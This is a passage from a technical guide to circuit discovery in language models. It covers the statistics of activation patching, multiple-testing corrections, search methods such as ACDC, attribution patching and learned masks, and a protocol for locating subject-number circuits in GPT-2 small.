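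A null result for a whole doesn't show that its parts have no effect, even if their effects add. In all six of Wang's settings, the joint effect of writers and cancellers was within 0.09 of the sum of their separate effects, but they still cancelled. It is safe to infer null parts from a null whole if the effects add and all have the same sign, because each part's effect then lies between zero and the whole's effect. Under the same conditions, it is also safe to infer a positive result for the whole from a positive result for a part.

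Heads that oppose each other can easily be mistaken for redundant ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, ablated heads in pairs. For two heads in layer 22, the separate changes to the output distribution summed to 0.019, but ablating both changed it by only 0.004. At least one head therefore had more than twice the effect alone that the two had together. The paper calls these heads mutually substitutable backups, but ablating two backups should do more damage than their separate effects suggest. The heads more probably push in opposite directions, although effects this small could also be mostly noise.

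To attribute an effect to subject number, rather than only measure its size, a researcher also needs the pairs described earlier that vary the noun, and a metric that responds to the noun. If patching a head changes both number and noun, but patching a direction inside it changes only number, the head contains a number signal, but its output isn't the number variable.

### Wording a null and a positive result

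A null result can support the claim that no unit of the kind tested, patched alone on the pairs used, changes the chosen metric by more than a stated amount. Each qualification excludes cases the search didn't test. For instance, "patched alone" leaves open the possibility that patching two heads together would change the answer.

A harmful unit can go undetected if the metric is already close to its minimum. Zhang and Nanda looked for heads in GPT-2 small that harm performance on the IOI task, and counted a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. One known harmful head, 11.10, failed this test when they measured the probability of the correct name. That probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 cut-off. The same intervention can also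 improve one metric and worsen another. In one of Wang's settings, removing writers and cancellers together lowered the average support for the correct label but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that it is small, so it matters how large an effect the test could have detected. Makou and colleagues handle this well in their study of whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy common and rare tokens. The extracted circuits had different connections, but a circuit extracted on one group of tokens worked about as well on the others. They report that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also report that they didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. As a positive control, they applied the same procedure to small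 transformers that used different components for two rules, and it detected the difference.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, turn the usual test around to put a number on what a search may have missed. Their null hypothesis is that a unit does have an effect of at least $\theta$. They patch many random subsets of units and, for each unit, compare the average effect $\bar e_+$ of subsets that contain it with the average effect $\bar e_-$ of subsets that don't. With $s$ as the standard error of that difference, the test statistic is

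$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar e_+ - \bar e_-|}{s}.$$

A large $t$ rules out an effect as big as $\theta$ in the unit tested. We can claim that no remaining unit has an effect that large only if every unit's test succeeds. The result therefore depends on the weakest test, and no correction for the number of units is needed. The value to report is the smallest $\theta$ for which every test succeeds.

This method assumes that effects add, but its failures can be informative. In the example with three equivalent heads, suppose each head enters the random subset with probability $p$. The expected difference for one head is then $2p(1-p)$ of the total effect, which is about 2% at $p = 0.01$ and 50% at $p = 0.5$, even though patching that head alone never changes the answer. Large random subsets can therefore expose redundant heads, though in a real network they also disturb many other parts of the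 computation.

A positive result should similarly state that patching this unit, on these pairs, changes this metric by at least this amount and changes these other outputs by no more than that amount. The limit on other outputs excludes units that every task needs. Li and Subramani found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. One of them is an attention sink, a head that directs most of its attention to the start of the text, so it is unlikely to be specific to any of the tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a positive patch only identifies activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts, and doesn't show that a circuit is the smallest one that works. The circuit may not be the only one that works, either. When Makou and colleagues repeated their search on similar inputs, they found structurally different circuits that did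 the same job.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes this wording formal by defining every score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. The distribution of interventions matters as much as the distribution of inputs. One compressed version of a small image classifier agreed with the original on 98.4% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between two images, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

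### What an exhaustive search costs

The table shows the number of units and combinations in GPT-2 small. The neurons are hidden MLP neurons. The third column is for the case where nothing has a real effect. The last column gives the chance of detecting a real effect three times its standard error after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Without the correction, that chance is 85%.

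| What the search tests | Number | Expected to pass a 5% test by chance | Chance of detecting the effect after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 12 | 0.6 | 55% |
| Heads | 144 | 7 | 28% |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 515 | 6% |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 1,843 | 3% |
| Triples of heads | 487,344 | 24,367 | 1% |

With 1,000 prompt pairs, testing every head takes 144,000 runs, and testing every set of three heads takes 487 million. Treating each token position separately multiplies these numbers. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to test for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

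Correcting for many tests is less costly than it looks. Asiaee uses a standard bound for scores between 0 and 1. To estimate an average to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

prompt pairs. For one unit, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 738. Dividing $\delta$ by 36,864 to cover every neuron raises it only to 2,841. But reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold takes a hundred times as many pairs.

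Small shared effects are therefore the main difficulty. Suppose an attention block has a clear effect of six standard errors, and its twelve heads share it equally. If the standard error stays the same, each head's effect is half a standard error, and a corrected search over all 144 heads would detect any given one of the twelve about 0.1% of the time. For a single head's effect to reach six standard errors, the experiment would need 144 times as many pairs. Testing the twelve heads together, as one planned test, takes far fewer pairs.

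Researchers can use a milder correction when they want a list of candidates. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th value is at most $qi/m$, and accepts the first $i$ results. Under its assumptions, this limits the expected share of false findings on the list to $q$. Wang used it with $q = 0.10$, then checked the selected groups on new prompts. Even this procedure accepts nothing if all the p-values are too large. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared the chosen heads with 20 random sets in each test, so no p-value could be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. A Bonferroni-type correction across the 12 settings required at least one p-value below 0.0042, which would have taken at least 239 random sets.

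These procedures assume that the researcher fixes the list of tests and the amount of data in advance. Asiaee's confidence intervals stay valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. On the IOI task, one version of them needed 102 samples to establish that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour, compared with 1,875 for a simpler version. However, the score counts any negative recovery as zero, so it can't reveal heads that do harm. The method in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls the share of false findings even when the number of hypotheses depends on the data. It was designed to find behaviours of whole models, but a search that chooses which heads to test as it goes faces the same statistical problem.

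### Coarse-to-fine search

One way to save runs is to test large units first:

1. Patch the output of each attention block.
2. Keep the blocks whose effect exceeds a threshold.
3. Patch the individual heads inside those blocks.

If three of the twelve blocks pass, the search takes 12 + 36 = 48 patches per prompt pair instead of 144. Each block's patch must replace only what that block adds to the residual stream, because patching the whole stream would not rule out any blocks.

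The search fails when the effects of a block's heads cancel, because it drops the block at step 2 without testing the heads separately. Patching a few random halves of each block before dropping it would catch most of these cases and takes little extra compute. If two heads have equal and opposite effects and the others have none, a random half separates the two about half the time, so five random halves would all fail to separate them about 3% of the time.

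### Greedy ranking

The simplest greedy search scores each unit alone and keeps the highest-scoring ones. With three equivalent heads and a metric that records only the answer, it finds none of them. ACDC, a widely used method from 2023, goes through the connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the metric. It would remove whichever of the three heads it reached first and keep the other two, because the answer then depends on both.

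In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out which kinds of search find which structures. Either of two inputs is enough to activate an OR gate, while an AND gate requires both.

| Search | OR gate, noising | AND gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | AND gate, denoising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy removal | Part | All | All | Part |
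| Gradient estimates | None | All | All | None |
| Learned masks | Part | All | All | Part |

Their remedy is to search in both directions and compare the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both have effects that add. This takes about twice as much computation as one search. It doesn't help a single-unit ranking with the three equivalent heads, because patching any one of them changes nothing in either direction.

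Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This removes noise, but it may also remove redundant parts. If two heads are interchangeable and each run keeps one of them at random, each head appears in about half the runs, so the procedure could discard both.

Fast approximations can add errors. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every unit from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the metric. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 through later layers, for a true total of 0.10. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total is 0.01, and the head drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging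 the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also recommend checking the top candidates with actual patching, which removes false positives but doesn't recover units ranked too low to be checked.

If the list of units is short enough, a researcher can test every combination. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, ran all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small and found that some heads with almost no effect alone had strong pairwise effects. They also show that testing only single units and pairs can miss effects. If the output depends on whether an odd number of three binary inputs equal 1, then knowing one or two of them doesn't improve a guess. A search that restores one or two units to an otherwise randomised network would find nothing, but restoring all three would solve the task. Noising would reveal each unit, since changing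 any one input changes the output.

### Learned masks and trained subspaces

A learned mask tests many units at once. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, apply masks to blocks, heads and neurons in the same search:

1. Give each unit a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and set its output to $m$ times its clean value plus $1-m$ times its corrupted value.
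2. Train the masks to preserve the model's output, with a penalty for every unit that stays on.
3. Round each mask to 0 or 1.
4. If a block or head ends up off, switch off everything inside it.

For GPT-2 small, the search uses 55,465 masks, and training takes less than six minutes. On IOI, it removed 76% of the heads and half of the MLP blocks, and the remaining circuit got 96% of prompts right. Earlier searches over coarse components alone had kept every MLP block, so many of the neurons they kept were unnecessary for the task.

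A mask of 0, however, shows only that the model can do the task without that unit while the others remain, not that the unit plays no part in it. Training favors dropping one of two interchangeable heads, since keeping both increases the penalty without improving performance. Step 4 can also discard a useful neuron because of the mask on its block. Haider and colleagues found that different random starts gave very similar circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, but a search can drop the same backup every time. A better check is to hold the whole circuit at its corrupted values and see whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the search missed something, and the researcher can repeat the search on the remaining units.

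A positive result for a trained subspace needs to be compared with whole-state patching, as described earlier. A null result shows only that training found no subspace of that size at that site. The network may not use the variable there, but it is also possible that the subspace was too small, the variable was encoded non-linearly or the training failed.

### A protocol for subject number

Current tools make it practical to run the same search with two kinds of unit. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) offer a library of thirteen search methods that can score either components or neurons, although ACDC works only with components. They also warn that a change in ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods, so both searches should use the same patches.

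One protocol for GPT-2 small treats each of the 24 attention and MLP blocks as a whole, and its heads or hidden neurons as the parts.

1. Write pairs such as "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table", and measure the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Write a second set that changes the noun but not its number, with a metric that responds to the noun. Set aside half of each for confirmation, and choose a threshold, say 5% of the total effect.
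2. Patch each block's output at the noun and at the last word, by noising and by denoising. Patch several random halves of every block that shows no effect.
3. Patch each of the 144 heads at the same positions. Rank the neurons by attribution patching, check the highest with real patches, and use random subsets to bound the effects of the rest.
4. Patch all the parts of each block together. The result must equal the effect of the block, or the code has an error. Then compare it with the sum of the separate effects. For neurons, compare the selected group with the remainder.
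5. Repeat the important tests on the prompts set aside. Use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for individual units and one planned test for each group.
6. Hold the units found so far at their corrupted values and repeat steps 2 and 3 to look for backups.

| Blocks | Heads or neurons | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One is positive | One part has most of the block's effect | That part carries number on these pairs. If it also moves the noun, look for a direction inside it |
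| One is positive | All are null, and their effects add up to the block's | Many parts share the signal, so the claim should be about the block |
| One is positive | All are null, and their effects add up to much less than the block's | The parts act jointly or replace one another, so test groups |
| One is null | Some are positive, with opposite signs | The parts cancel |
| One is null | All are null | The block has no detectable effect when patched alone, but step 6 may reveal a backup |
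| All are null, but the total effect is large | All are null | Several layers share or duplicate the signal, so patch groups of blocks |
| One is null | Only a trained direction is positive | The patch can change the verb, but this isn't evidence that the network uses the direction |

Suppose the total effect is −6, the attention block in layer 8 has an effect of −1.2, and each of its twelve heads has an effect of about −0.1. A search over heads alone would report nothing in layer 8, and a search over blocks alone might suggest that the layer contains a "number head". Both searches together would show more exactly that, on these pairs, patching any one head in layer 8 changes the logit difference by about 2% of the total effect, and patching all twelve changes it by 20%. The next experiment would be to train a direction in the block's output and test whether it accounts for that 20%, without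 exceeding it, while leaving the noun unchanged.
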